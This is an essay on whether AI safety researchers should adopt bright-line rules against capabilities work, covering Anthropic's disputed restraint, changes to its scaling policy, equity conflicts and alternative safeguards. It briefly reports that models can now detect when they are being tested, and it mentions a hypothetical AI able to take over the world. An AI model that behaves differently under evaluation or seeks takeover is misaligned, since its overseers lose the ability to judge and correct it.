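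A ban is also the wrong remedy for a bias towards abstaining. In the earlier model with m = −1, a researcher who underrates every project by one unit accepts only excellent ones. Her judgement yields about +0.03 per project, which is still better than the ban, because the ban would rule out the few projects she was right to accept.

### Someone less careful will do it

The researcher in the example told herself that another engineer would do the work if she refused, which made the harm look smaller. People often add that the other engineer would be less careful, so that doing the work looks beneficial. Shah pointed out that the first claim can't justify capabilities work by itself, because it gives nobody a reason to do the work.

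Conjecture answered the first claim by arguing that a small acceleration early on can have large effects later, because progress compounds. Shah objected that this is false if capabilities grow exponentially. If dC/dt = kC, a discovery that multiplies capabilities C by a factor f brings every later milestone forward by ln f ÷ k. If capabilities double every year, a 10% improvement brings a milestone forward by about seven weeks, whether it is two years away or twenty. Another commenter noted that faster-than-exponential growth might behave differently, but nobody in the discussion had a model of it.

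The acceleration may even shrink with time. In the reply to Conjecture, the writer, apparently Christiano, argues that making AI look a year more advanced today might bring AGI only half a year closer, because building data centres and training new researchers still takes time. If a year shortly before AGI is worth two years now, the loss and the gain cancel out. The writer still thought that by 2023 faster progress was probably harmful, though less harmful than it looks.

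The claim about carefulness is easier to test for companies than for individuals. If the staff of four companies each believe that theirs is the most careful, at least three of the four groups are wrong. Individuals at all four companies could each be right that they are more careful than whoever would otherwise have their job. However, an individual rarely knows who that person would be, and has an obvious motive to think them less careful.

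Even when the claim is true, the benefit can be tiny. *What Deontological Bars?* describes a choice between two companies, one whose product has a 90% chance of ending in disaster and one whose product has an 80% chance. Suppose one of them will win the race, and a researcher's help makes the safer company one percentage point more likely to win. Her help reduces the risk of disaster by 0.01 × 0.10, or a tenth of a percentage point. If her work also speeds up the race enough to raise the risk at both companies by more than that, she has made things worse. Nobody can estimate these two effects accurately enough to be sure which is larger.

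Bright-line rules are meant to block this kind of excuse. Anyone can make it about any project that somebody else might do, and it sounds just as convincing when it is false.

### Weighing effects or refusing to

In a LessWrong discussion of Anthropic involving Mikhail Samin, a critic of the company, two other people argued about whether the excuse could ever be a good reason. One defended the general idea behind the company, that someone might reduce extinction risk by building a leading AI company and using its influence to promote better norms and regulation, though he was not confident that Anthropic itself does good. His opponent considered this a plan to build a doomsday machine and thought no expected benefit could justify it.

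The defender gave two reasons why the argument from the prohibition on murder doesn't apply to capabilities work. First, society broadly agrees on that prohibition, so a murderer damages an arrangement that protects everyone. Second, if you don't kill someone, he stays alive, but if you don't build AGI, somebody else may build it and everyone may die anyway. These are plausible examples of the good arguments for deontology that Christiano thought were missing.

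The defender's opponent replied that even if several people plan to murder Bob, you may not murder him yourself in a way slightly less likely to succeed. The defender instead compared AI companies to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a dying patient. His opponent answered that a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and the public has not consented to the risk of extinction. He also denied that anyone has to accept AGI as inevitable, and compared those who do to a general who is certain that war will come and so never has to take responsibility for starting it.

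The opponent and the defender disagreed less about the value of rules than it first seemed. The opponent thought people should follow rules against lying and stealing because they can't foresee all the consequences of breaking them. He also thought a company would be less clearly wrong if it loudly told the public that it was building a potential doomsday machine and lobbied the government to shut down its industry. The defender concluded that they disagreed only about how good the reasons had to be. A third participant corrected him, pointing out that the warning works more like a request for consent than a benefit to weigh against the risk.

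The defender proposed an exception for cases where the disaster may happen anyway and you believe, after allowing for your own biases, that you can make it less likely. Almost everyone at a frontier company could claim this exception, so it has the same weakness as the one Soares offered.

But his opponent also relied on a prediction about consequences, namely that if Anthropic shut down to avoid causing human extinction, many people, including employees of its competitors, would take the danger more seriously. That may be true of a company worth many billions of dollars. Hardly anyone would notice if the researcher in the example turned down the job, so this part of the case for refusing is much weaker for her.

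### What the verdict depends on

The first empirical disagreement is about how harmful the forbidden work is on average. If Christiano's estimate is roughly right, most safety research that also advances capabilities does more good than harm, and a constant bias would not justify banning it. If Hendrycks is right about how much InstructGPT sped up the race, such research could do more harm than good on average. They disagree much less about work meant to advance capabilities, which both expect to do more damage.

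People also disagree about how strong the bias is and in which direction it runs. A researcher with a large offer from a frontier company has more reason to bind herself to a fixed rule than one whose friends would be disappointed if she accepted. A single rule will probably be too strict for one or too weak for the other.

The remaining disagreement is about how much good the best forbidden projects would do, and whether they could wait. A ban could prevent the work that matters most if safety depends on experiments that also make models more capable, but it does little harm if researchers can do the same experiments a year later on models somebody else has built.

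On present evidence, the arguments for a fixed rule apply fairly well to work that deliberately advances frontier capabilities, where the average harm is probably larger and waiting is often possible. They apply poorly to safety research that advances capabilities as a side effect, unless Christiano's estimate is several times too low.

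## What happened when AI organisations drew such a line?

In 2021, a group of researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic as a company that would put safety first. Several people who knew the company in its early years understood that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Its models are now among the most capable in the world, and people still disagree about whether it had made such a promise and broken it.

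### What Anthropic said and what others heard

Anthropic's founders wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that AI might change the world as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and that they weren't confident this would go well. That is a reason to do safety research, but it doesn't determine how capable the company may make its own models. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an employee, said that Anthropic wanted to avoid "making things worse (advancing capabilities, race dynamics, etc)". *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post that quotes him, concedes that this was not a hard public commitment. Without such a commitment, a company that wants to avoid advancing capabilities can still advance them when the benefits look large enough.

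The stronger claims come from private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, got the impression from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, talked to Amodei in late October 2022 and remembers a more detailed policy. Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but release only weaker ones, to avoid intensifying the race while staying close enough to the frontier to matter. Gwern thought the first releases fitted this policy. Claude 2 could take in longer texts than its competitors but was much weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4.

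*Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, an online discussion of the founders' document, includes a comment from someone who had spoken to an employee. According to the commenter, the employee said Anthropic wanted to stay close behind the leading AI developers so that its experiments would be relevant, but not take the lead, which would speed up the race. The commenter already had doubts, because the first Claude seemed to be ahead of anything available to the public when it came out.

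Anthropic held back at least once. It kept its early chatbot private before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Amodei has said it did so for fear of accelerating the race. Richard Ngo calls this laudable even in *What just happened?* (2026), his long attack on the conduct of alignment researchers. One of Ngo's readers thought that Anthropic's chatbot would otherwise probably have become the household name, with the political influence that brings. If so, Anthropic gave up a lot, which suggests that its early restraint was sincere.

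### The Claude 3 dispute

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, announcing that the models set "new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks" and that the largest, Opus, outperformed its competitors on most of the common tests. A commenter on *Anthropic AI made the right call* compared this announcement with what Moskovitz had understood, and accused Anthropic's staff of lying about the company's plans.

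Whether Claude 3 crossed the line depends on whose version of it one uses. If Anthropic's test results were right, the release broke the policy that Gwern remembered, since Opus was no longer second best. Under Moskovitz's version, the answer depends on what "meaningfully" means. Opus came out a year after GPT-4, and a defender argued that OpenAI surely had something better in preparation, so Anthropic might still have been behind the real frontier. The employee's version is similarly ambiguous, because "the front of the pack" could mean the best model on sale or the best model in any laboratory. A bright-line rule would have specified the competitors, the tests and the margin beforehand.

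People who believe there was a commitment point out that Moskovitz and Gwern, who are very different people, got much the same understanding from Amodei. They add that many others shared this understanding and so were surprised by the Claude 3 results. One participant in the dispute said an Anthropic employee remembered the idea as widespread in 2022.

Other accounts cast doubt on whether Anthropic made such a commitment. One employee, who joined in 2023 but had been closely involved in the safety community since before Anthropic existed, had basically never heard of one until Claude 3 came out. This employee also said the colleague's recollection had been misreported. Another participant remembered a vaguer strategy of thinking carefully about each release and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety research. Some employees later told a critic that holding back may have been a priority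 for a time but was never an explicit policy.

Both accounts could be honest, since Amodei may have described what he then intended and his listeners may have taken it as a promise. But that impression helped Anthropic among effective altruists, who might otherwise have been warier of a new AI company, and Anthropic had good reason to correct them if they were wrong. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* criticises the company for failing to clarify its position even after the confusion over Claude 3.

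Critics also cited an account of Anthropic telling investors that it hoped for a lead nobody could close. One reader saw no contradiction, because a company can be far ahead without selling its best model. That is a fair reading of what Moskovitz and Gwern reported, and on that reading their versions would have forbidden little. A rule about launches may ease public competition, but it lets a company advance the frontier as far as it likes in private.

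Whatever the line was, Anthropic no longer keeps to it. In late September 2026, its Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests of AI models.

### Reasons for working at the frontier

Anthropic's main early argument was that safety researchers need capable models to study. In a paper that Ngo quotes, its researchers wrote that people once had an excuse for not tackling alignment directly, because there was no capable general-purpose AI to experiment on, but that large language models had removed this excuse. Ngo objects that the assistant they wanted to align did not exist either, so they had to build it first. It became the predecessor of Claude.

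Anthropic employees also talk about beating OpenAI or China. Ngo finds this especially hard to accept from Amodei, who led the scaling up of GPT-3 at OpenAI and so helped start the race that Anthropic now gives as a reason to compete. One could reply that the race exists whoever started it. One of Ngo's readers argued that even a company with no commercial ambitions would have to match the frontier to have much effect on safety.

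One former MIRI researcher accepts most of this. He thinks it is probably good that Anthropic has pushed the frontier, and that the world would probably be worse if its staff had resisted more. But he also thinks its leaders were either dishonest about whether they would push it or negligent in predicting their own behaviour. Anyone considering a personal rule could make the second mistake. A person who says she will never do something, but hasn't arranged for anything to stop her, is only predicting how she will act once money and competition arrive, even if she is sincere.

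### A written promise

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, tied the development of more capable models to safeguards against the dangers they would bring. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* quotes Sarah Myers West, who helps run the institute, as saying this meant the company would stop building its tools if it believed they had outgrown its ability to control them. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes a pause least likely when the race is closest. Anthropic could answer that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead. That may be true, but it is also the excuse that fixed rules are meant to block. The policy had shifted before. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define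 its fourth level of safety precautions by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025, it released a model under third-level precautions without having published a definition of the fourth, and a spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated. A critic has since asked what the policy adds if Anthropic can properly amend it whenever keeping it becomes too burdensome.

### Rules about publication

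MIRI, the institute where Nate Soares works, drew a line that is easier to keep. In 2018 it made its research "nondisclosed by default", so results stayed inside the institute unless somebody decided to release them. Ngo attributes this to concern about capabilities externalities, and gives it as an example of an organisation sacrificing prestige for its principles. Under the policy, researchers had to justify publishing a result rather than withholding it.

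At the end of 2020, MIRI said that its main research under this policy had largely failed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the secrecy prevented any harm. The former MIRI researcher who defends Anthropic's frontier work joined one of these secret projects when he was 23. He now describes that as a really risky thing to do to one's own judgement, though he thinks the risk was reasonable and says that MIRI knew about it and tried to reduce it. People who can't discuss their work with outsiders lose critics who might notice that they are fooling themselves, so a rule against publication can make self-deception harder to catch even if it protects the world from their results.

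In 2022, Conjecture adopted a policy on hazardous information that sorted projects into secret, private and public, according to who was allowed to know about them. Like Leake's rule, it restricted who could hear about an idea but did not prohibit anyone from pursuing it.

Some people have held back ideas without any written policy. Jan Kulveit belongs to a research group in Prague that studies the alignment of complex systems. In early 2023, he and his colleagues discussed letting language models write out their thoughts, and building software around them so they could act as agents. They considered both easy ways to advance capabilities, so they published nothing and worked on theory. Other people soon developed the same ideas, which are now standard.

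Kulveit writes in a comment on Ngo's post that nobody gets credit for steps they didn't take. His group might have grown and made its members famous if it had pursued those ideas, but instead it had trouble keeping people and raising money until 2026. One reader suggested that researchers publish a cryptographic hash of a withheld idea and reveal the idea once somebody else has found it. Another reader had considered this and decided that proving the idea was good wasn't worth the work.

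The pseudonymous researcher Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step before it answers, more than a year before it became widespread. Ngo understands that she kept fairly quiet about it to avoid speeding up AI progress. A commenter who had pressed EleutherAI, an open research group, not to publicise the same technique is unsure whether the pressure made any difference and might not apply it again.

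MIRI and Kulveit's group seem to have kept to their restrictions, while Anthropic did not keep to whatever restriction it had. But MIRI is a nonprofit and Kulveit's group is small, and neither has investors to satisfy or a product to sell. Their record shows that researchers can keep to such restrictions when the pressure is fairly light, but it is poor evidence of what someone with an offer from a frontier company would do.

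### Did motivated reasoning wear the boundary away?

Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, argues that over the past decade the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning, because alignment researchers kept finding reasons why their capabilities work was really for safety. One of his examples is WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI project that let a language model browse the internet. He remembers its leader, John Schulman, arguing that models would be more honest if they could look things up, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined. The project became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

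Another example is the argument that progress now makes later progress less abrupt by reducing the "overhang", the community's term for untapped potential for a sudden jump. Christiano used this argument to defend RLHF. Ngo accepts that it could be right in principle. But safety researchers used it to defend faster progress in algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness of AI, each time assuming that something else would limit progress afterwards. He says the limiting factor was always whatever nobody in the community had yet decided to work on.

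Ngo blames individuals for rationalising, but he also blames the community for letting them. Its members were afraid to criticise powerful people and customarily assumed good faith, so they rarely said in public that a colleague was engaging in motivated reasoning. He includes himself in this criticism, having recently found that he once downvoted a post on the subject, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He also admits that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined the company.

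He argues that people who tend to produce the opposite of what they say they want should not have great power. This is similar to the self-protection argument, but applied to a whole field. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, since he does not trust himself to make an estimate on that scale.

But judging other people's motives is risky, and Ngo made at least one mistake. He criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how AI improves with scale. He withdrew the criticism after readers told him that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months and that, according to one source, Amodei had opposed publishing it.

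The most substantial reply came from Sam Marks, who leads scalable oversight research at Anthropic. He agreed that he would have made many of the same choices as Christiano, and that he should change course if those choices had made things worse, but he thought Ngo had not shown that they had. Marks argued that successful alignment research will nearly always make AI more profitable, so a list of the ways it has done so proves little. He also thought the present situation could be much worse, since today's models could be doing far more damage than they are, people can read much of their reasoning, and they help somewhat with tasks that nobody can score automatically. Finally, he argued that alignment researchers do worse science when they avoid any question that looks related to capabilities.

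Marks has an obvious interest in the answer, but a commenter called Lukas made a similar point. The people Ngo criticises thought faster progress was a downside that other benefits could outweigh. To show that they reasoned badly by their own standards, Ngo has to weigh the downside against the benefits, and he declines to. Ngo answered that people can't make such comparisons reliably when they want a particular result. He would treat any argument that relies on hard-to-check alternatives as a rationalisation by default, unless the person making it had shown integrity, for example by criticising an employer in public. Lukas thought a community that enforced this rule would demand too much conformity and reject too many good plans.

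Lukas also pointed out that Christiano and another researcher had left OpenAI for a small theoretical organisation, which is surprising if they mainly wanted status. Ngo replied that people get most of the rewards from a few years at a company like OpenAI, so their leaving is not very surprising. That could be right, but the status explanation is hard to test if it fits both researchers who stay and researchers who leave.

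Lukas's objection works against Ngo's history, which can't show that the field did more harm than good, but it is weaker against his warning. If nobody can check the comparison of harm and good, nobody can tell whether a researcher has made it honestly, and a community that never asks will drift towards whatever its members are paid to do.

### Erosion or sound revision?

Anthropic's change of position does not prove motivated reasoning, because people should sometimes change a rule. It helps to ask whether the reason for the change was foreseeable when the rule was made. If it was, a sincere rule-maker had already decided that the rule should survive it. Competition and commercial pressure were easy to foresee. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's *Core views*, Matuschak complained that the founders said nothing about incentives, although they, their funders and their employees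 would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate".

Timing gives Anthropic a partial defence. Gwern talked to Amodei a month before ChatGPT came out, and few people expected it to set off a public race on that scale. A plan from October 2022 could reasonably have changed by the following spring. But the employee who spoke of staying near the front, rather than at it, did so after ChatGPT's release. The competition has since become larger and richer, but it hasn't changed in kind.

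Another test is who gained from the change. Anthropic, its investors and the employees who own shares in it all did. They would have gained even if the change was wise, so this proves nothing alone, but it is a reason to ask for better evidence than the company's word. Anthropic had also benefited earlier from a reputation for restraint, based on the impression that there was a line it would not cross.

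The last test is whether people with nothing to gain agreed. The former MIRI researcher supports Anthropic's work at the frontier but not how its leaders described their intentions. Wei Dai, who has long taken part in debates about AI safety, turned down a chance to invest in the company. He thought its activities would increase the risk of human extinction and did not want a stake that might bias him in its favour. He is about as disinterested as anyone in the dispute, but he objected to the company's plans from the beginning, so his objection can't show that a later change was unjustified.

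Ngo wrote in August 2026 that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the change, and he suspects that the staff got used to it gradually. They may instead have agreed with it, or never believed there was a rule to break. Jacob Coxon resigned a few weeks later, but he spoke about the danger of the technology and did not accuse the company of breaking a promise about the frontier.

These tests count moderately against Anthropic, but the record has large gaps. There is no agreed wording of the original restraint and no date on which it ended. Nobody has published a transcript of Amodei's conversations with Moskovitz or Gwern, and outsiders don't know whether anyone at the company argued for keeping the line.

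The change to the Responsible Scaling Policy is easier to judge because both versions are in writing. Anthropic already had powerful competitors in 2023, so it could have foreseen that they might not pause when it did, and it gained by allowing itself to continue. The change therefore looks more like erosion than revision. It would look less like erosion if independent experts had examined it beforehand and agreed that pausing alone would make the world more dangerous.

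## What protection is there short of a flat prohibition?

A researcher can rewrite a personal rule as easily as Anthropic could rewrite its own policy. Some people accept this and try to make their judgement more trustworthy by changing what they stand to gain or by telling others in advance what they think. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) explains in unusual detail how he did this when he moved from a large funder of AI safety work to a frontier company.

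### Carlsmith's decision

Carlsmith went to Anthropic to help write the document describing how its model, Claude, should behave. He thought his background suited the task, and after years of writing about frontier companies from a distance, he wanted to see how one works. He acknowledged an important objection, that the worst dangers may come from AI systems that disobey such a document, however well written. The job isn't obviously capabilities work, so only one of the four versions of the rule, the ban on working for a frontier company, clearly forbids it.

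He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In his view, the only viable justification for trying to build it is that someone else will do so anyway. He still judged that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a frontier company can share evidence of danger, set an example for the industry and support regulation. A world without Anthropic seemed worse to him, though he admitted he was less sure of this than he would like.

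He also didn't think the answer settled whether he should work there. He wrote that, as a first approximation, anyone who joins an institution strengthens whatever it is already doing, but one person's work can have the opposite effect. People have to look at each case and adjust for their biases.

Carlsmith named several such biases. A company can be an echo chamber, and people absorb the opinions of those around them. Employees may come to rely on a salary, or hold shares that make them reluctant to harm the company's business. They may also stop saying what they think in public, because of formal restrictions or just to avoid friction. He took a precaution against each:

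- He had already published his main views on AI, and he planned to keep talking to people who disagree with Anthropic.
- He would try to arrange his spending so that he could comfortably leave, or see the shares lose their value.
- Before accepting, he agreed with Anthropic that it would approve only what he wrote about his own work there. He could write freely about everything else if he made clear that he spoke for himself.

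The published views are probably the most useful of these, because they let other people notice a change. If Carlsmith decides in two years that the danger is tiny, his readers can ask what persuaded him. But he declined to promise that his opinions would not move towards his colleagues', because he saw no strong enough reason to distrust his future conclusions. Someone who accepts the self-protection argument would say his job is such a reason.

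In the comments, Greg Colbourn wrote that the post reads like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and accused Carlsmith of straining to justify a decision he knew was wrong. He added that Carlsmith could have campaigned for an international treaty instead. The philosopher Richard Chappell replied that Carlsmith just disagreed with Colbourn about which arguments were stronger. Chappell's explanation is at least as plausible, but nobody can test either by reading the post. The post does show that a person can list nearly every reason to distrust his own judgement and still have to rely on it.

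### The argument over equity

Adam Scholl, who had proposed that AI companies pay risk assessors in cash, made the sharpest challenge when he asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking equity. He argued that anyone evaluating Claude's character should first make sure they won't lose huge sums if they conclude that further training or release is unsafe, and that ideally they should sell their other AI investments too.

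Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing the shares would remove much of it. But he wasn't willing to turn down that much money casually. He mentioned donations, security, freedom in later career choices, and help for his family and perhaps children, and said he was giving weight to his own interests as well as the world's. He decided to accept the shares for now, talk to colleagues and friends as he learned more about the role, and give up the shares later if that seemed right, but he set no date for reconsidering.

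The timing is bad because Carlsmith will reconsider after months among people who hold the same shares, and by then giving up his shares may mean losing money he already thinks of as his.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who holds equity in the company, said the equity hardly affects his decisions. He doesn't notice it influencing him when he argues internally for something that would cost Anthropic money, and he wasn't sure he had ever thought about it in that setting. He said that if its value influenced him much, he would put more effort into reducing his taxes. Another participant replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about money is poor evidence that it has no effect. Thomas accepted that outsiders could reasonably suspect him, but he remained quite sure that equity accounted for a tiny part of his bias.

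The reply is right about introspection, since experiments show that people are bad at detecting their own biases, but it doesn't show that Thomas is wrong. His point about taxes is better evidence because it concerns what he does. Still, someone can neglect his tax return and enjoy believing that his employer is good for the world. Thomas's profile in October 2024 placed him on the pretraining team, so he may not have been among the risk assessors Scholl had most in mind.

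Thomas thought that his social circle, his secure and prestigious job and the pleasure of being in the know all put far more pressure on his beliefs than equity did. He guessed that living in Berkeley or San Francisco affects a person's views on these questions at least ten times as much as equity does. Another commenter recalled a similar argument, that having all your friends and colleagues believe something is probably more compromising than owning shares. The commenter thought this might be true, but concluded that people should refuse the equity and also have an explicit plan for dealing with their friends' influence. That seems the better response, because a second source of bias doesn't justify keeping the first. The commenter said that AI pessimists need such a plan too.

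Participants also disagreed about whether holding shares makes a warning more or less believable. Inside a company, an employee who says "this will cost me money too" may persuade colleagues who would ignore someone with nothing to lose. The public can't easily tell what is in a company's interest, and many people assume that talk of extinction is marketing. They had reason to suspect this when Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. Olson (2026), in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, reports the remark alongside Anthropic's plans for a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion. At that valuation, a 0.001% stake would be worth $20 million.

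### Who decides, and when?

Carlsmith's precautions leave him free to make an exception whenever he finds a good reason. Four other arrangements are stricter without permanently forbidding capabilities work. Two useful points of comparison are who decides on an exception and when, because the lawsuit and commission experiments suggest that people judge best when they have no stake in the outcome or don't yet know what their stake is.

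| Arrangement | Who decides on an exception | When |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's precautions | The researcher | At any time |
| Presumption that only an outsider can lift | People with no stake in the job | After the offer, before she accepts |
| Published red lines | The researcher | Before she starts, though she later judges whether the company has crossed one |
| Cash pay, pledges or divestment | The researcher | At any time, but with less to gain |
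| Ban with an expiry date | The researcher | Only on a date she chose before the offer |

### A presumption that only an outsider can lift

Suppose the researcher with the job offer decides to refuse capabilities work unless three people outside the company, chosen before she started looking for jobs, agree that a project is worth it. The salary and the enjoyment of building the critic model then have little direct effect on the decision, because the panel members will get neither. Her status is harder to deal with. A panel of her friends may want to please her, and a panel of campaigners against the companies may lose standing by saying yes.

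The panel doesn't know the project, so she can still influence its decision by leaving things out, such as how her criticisms might help train the main model. She can also replace a panel that refuses. A commenter on Carlsmith's post observed that career decisions depend on things outsiders can hardly see, such as how well someone fits a team, so even an honest panel will make mistakes.

The choice of judges matters as much as their independence. In a related discussion, one participant quoted an argument for answering to a small group of trusted people, such as auditors, who examine one's actions closely and in a way that a wider audience can see. According to the argument, people who try to answer to the public as a whole end up following the crudest version of its values, while those who answer to a circle too much like themselves get no useful criticism.

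The panel also needs a standard. A former OpenAI researcher proposed that nobody should impose serious risks on others without overwhelming evidence of benefit, and suggested that the benefits might have to be ten times the harms. In the earlier example, shifting five estimates by 20% each made a project with half as much benefit as harm appear to have 1.35 times as much. That would pass a test requiring 1.1 times as much, but to reach ten times, the project's researcher would have to shift every estimate by about 56%, which a panel should notice. After a critic objected that a tenfold margin would cripple honest people, the former OpenAI researcher dropped it and suggested requiring a 95% chance of doing more good than harm, after allowing for bias. The panel would then have to judge a probability that nobody can check, which gives the project's researcher more room to argue.

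No safety researcher is known to have handed such a decision to a panel, but companies have tried weaker versions. Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people without a financial stake would choose some of its directors. Thomas bought a copy of the company's 2025 certificate of incorporation and found that holders of 85% of the voting stock can override the Trust, as can certain combinations of smaller groups. Under a newer clause, some board decisions may need the support of either a director chosen by investors or 61% of the directors. On a board of five, three directors chosen by the Trust would make up only 60%, so they could not make those decisions alone. Thomas had not seen the agreement that lists these decisions, but thought they might include dismissing the chief executive. He was more worried about how much the trustees know about AI safety and how closely they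 follow the company.

Outsiders can also review a decision without having any power over it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, questioned the methods behind an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. The review gave readers a second opinion, but it did not meet the presumption's requirement that Anthropic's next step depend on METR's consent.

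### Published red lines

In a comment on Elmore's post urging people to quit frontier companies, Jason asked how people who join anyway could protect themselves. He suggested that they publicly commit to yellow lines, at which they would seriously consider changing course, and red lines, at which they promise to do so. He also suggested living on far less than their salary and keeping enough friends outside the company that they would still have friends if they left. He was open to being told that none of this works.

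Publicly stated red lines give an employee a reputational reason to quit, which counters her financial reason to stay. If she has told everyone that she will quit if her company releases a model in breach of its own safety policy, she will be embarrassed if she stays after it does. Red lines also make her less likely to accept a change just because it happened gradually. Jacob Coxon told Mills that models' ability to detect when people are testing them used to be science fiction and is now "just a daily fact" of the work. A researcher who had written in 2023 that she would leave when this happened would have to leave or explain in public why she no longer minded. What she wrote would also remind her of her earlier objection, which she might otherwise forget.

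Red lines do little to stop a researcher's excitement about her work from biasing her judgment. They usually describe what the company must not do, so she can spend years on a fascinating capabilities project without the company crossing one. She can also set them so far out that only a catastrophe would cross them, or word them too loosely. "I will leave if the company becomes reckless" is useless because she has to decide for herself what counts as reckless.

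A different problem with precise lines is that the decision to stop may depend on more than any test can measure. An interviewer asked Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, what would make him halt development. Speaking for himself, he said he could not name a test result that would. If an AI system might be able to take over the world but nobody knew whether it wanted to, his answer would depend on what a pause could achieve, including whether other companies would follow or laugh at it. This is a sensible way to run a company, but it makes a published line almost impossible to write. An individual has an easier task, because she only has to say when she will stop helping.

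Carlsmith came close to setting a red line. He wrote that if Anthropic kept him from doing roughly the public writing he wants to do, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. His readers can partly check whether this has happened by counting his essays. He also said he would leave if he concluded that the job was a mistake, but he named no event that would lead him to this conclusion. Similarly, he thinks Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race alone, but he did not say under what conditions. Michael Dickens asked him for those conditions, which a red line has to specify.

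The best-documented outcome of publishing a red line comes from a company, Anthropic, which published a pledge to pause and dropped it in a later version of its policy. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic can change this version at any time, and that readers should treat it as a plan rather than a set of commitments. Publication let critics see exactly what had changed, but it did not prevent the change. An individual who publishes red lines can also revise them, perhaps with fewer people watching.

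A researcher who plans to resign in public protest should also check whether her contract restricts what she can say. The former OpenAI researcher says that the company threatened in its exit agreements to take away departing staff's vested shares, worth millions of dollars, if they criticised it, and that it hid these terms from current employees. OpenAI later began to undo the arrangement. Carlsmith says that Anthropic also once had secret non-disparagement agreements, but has stopped using and enforcing them.

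### Removing the incentive

People who hold no equity in their company should be less biased. A commenter on *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity* thought shares would be fine for evaluators of perfect integrity, who could later prove their sincerity by acting against their own interests, but preferred cash given the people who actually work at AI companies. Cash pay can help only with evaluators who fail to sound the alarm, and the commenter also asked how much of the danger comes from them and how much from companies that ignore the alarm.

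Paying researchers in cash instead of shares leaves their jobs as prestigious and exciting as before. Carlsmith noted that employees may also avoid making trouble to protect a cash salary. He distinguished between paying all staff in cash, paying only safety staff in cash without reducing their total pay, and expecting safety staff to accept less. The last could drive people with a moderate interest in safety towards capabilities jobs, where they would still get shares. A company could undermine any of these schemes by paying bonuses that rise with its valuation.

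Pledging shares to charity gives less protection than it seems to. Thomas has made a legally binding pledge of half his equity, and says that Anthropic matches relatively early employees' donations three to one on up to half their shares. Suppose such an employee pledges half of her $4 million in shares, and the company matches her in shares. If the price falls by a quarter, she loses $500,000 instead of $1 million, but her charities lose $2 million. The pledge has halved her selfish reason to want the company to succeed and added a larger unselfish one. Thomas argued that this changes little in his own case, because colleagues already plan to give far larger sums to causes he supports. If so, he would have a motive to favour Anthropic's success even if he owned no shares.

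Divestment removes more of the motive, but employees of a private company can sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. Thomas had not yet had a chance to sell when he described his pledge in 2025. Anthropic has now filed for a public listing, so its staff should eventually be able to sell on the open market and have one less excuse for waiting.

Coxon's resignation comes closest to a completed case. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon accused the companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He left before his Anthropic shares vested, so nobody can say he was protecting their value. Mills contrasts him with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares secure. But Coxon had not refused equity when he joined.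 His case shows that the weeks before vesting are a good time to reconsider a job, because the researcher already knows what the work is like but doesn't yet own the shares.

### A ban with an expiry date

A researcher could also forbid herself capabilities work for twelve months and reconsider on a fixed date. Until then, she would make no exceptions for a salary, a colleague or a beautiful idea, so the ban would protect her from all three pressures as well as a permanent ban would. It is also easier to keep, because she doesn't have to believe that all capabilities work is wrong. Many experiments can wait a year, and if the rule turns out to be a mistake, she has lost only that year of capabilities work. A year is still a lot for someone who expects AGI in three years, since it is a third of the time she thinks is left.

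All three pressures return on the review date. A company that wants to hire her can hold its offer open until then, and she can spend the last month of the ban arranging interviews, so the date protects her only if no offer is waiting. She also has to decide whether the ban lapses or continues if she does nothing. If it lapses, forgetting about it has the same effect as deciding to end it, whereas if it continues, she must at least give a reason to end it.

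No researcher is known to have tried this and reported the result. The joint pledge that researchers proposed in 2026 is also temporary, but it depends on enough colleagues joining. Anthropic's new policy calls for risk reports every three to six months, which resembles a schedule of reviews. But the company can amend the policy between reports, so the schedule doesn't restrict when it may make an exception.

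An expiring ban works better with a panel. The researcher could promise that the ban will renew every year unless her three outsiders agree to end it, and that they will not meet while she has a job offer. They would then judge a kind of work instead of a particular job, before anyone, including her, knew what she stood to gain.
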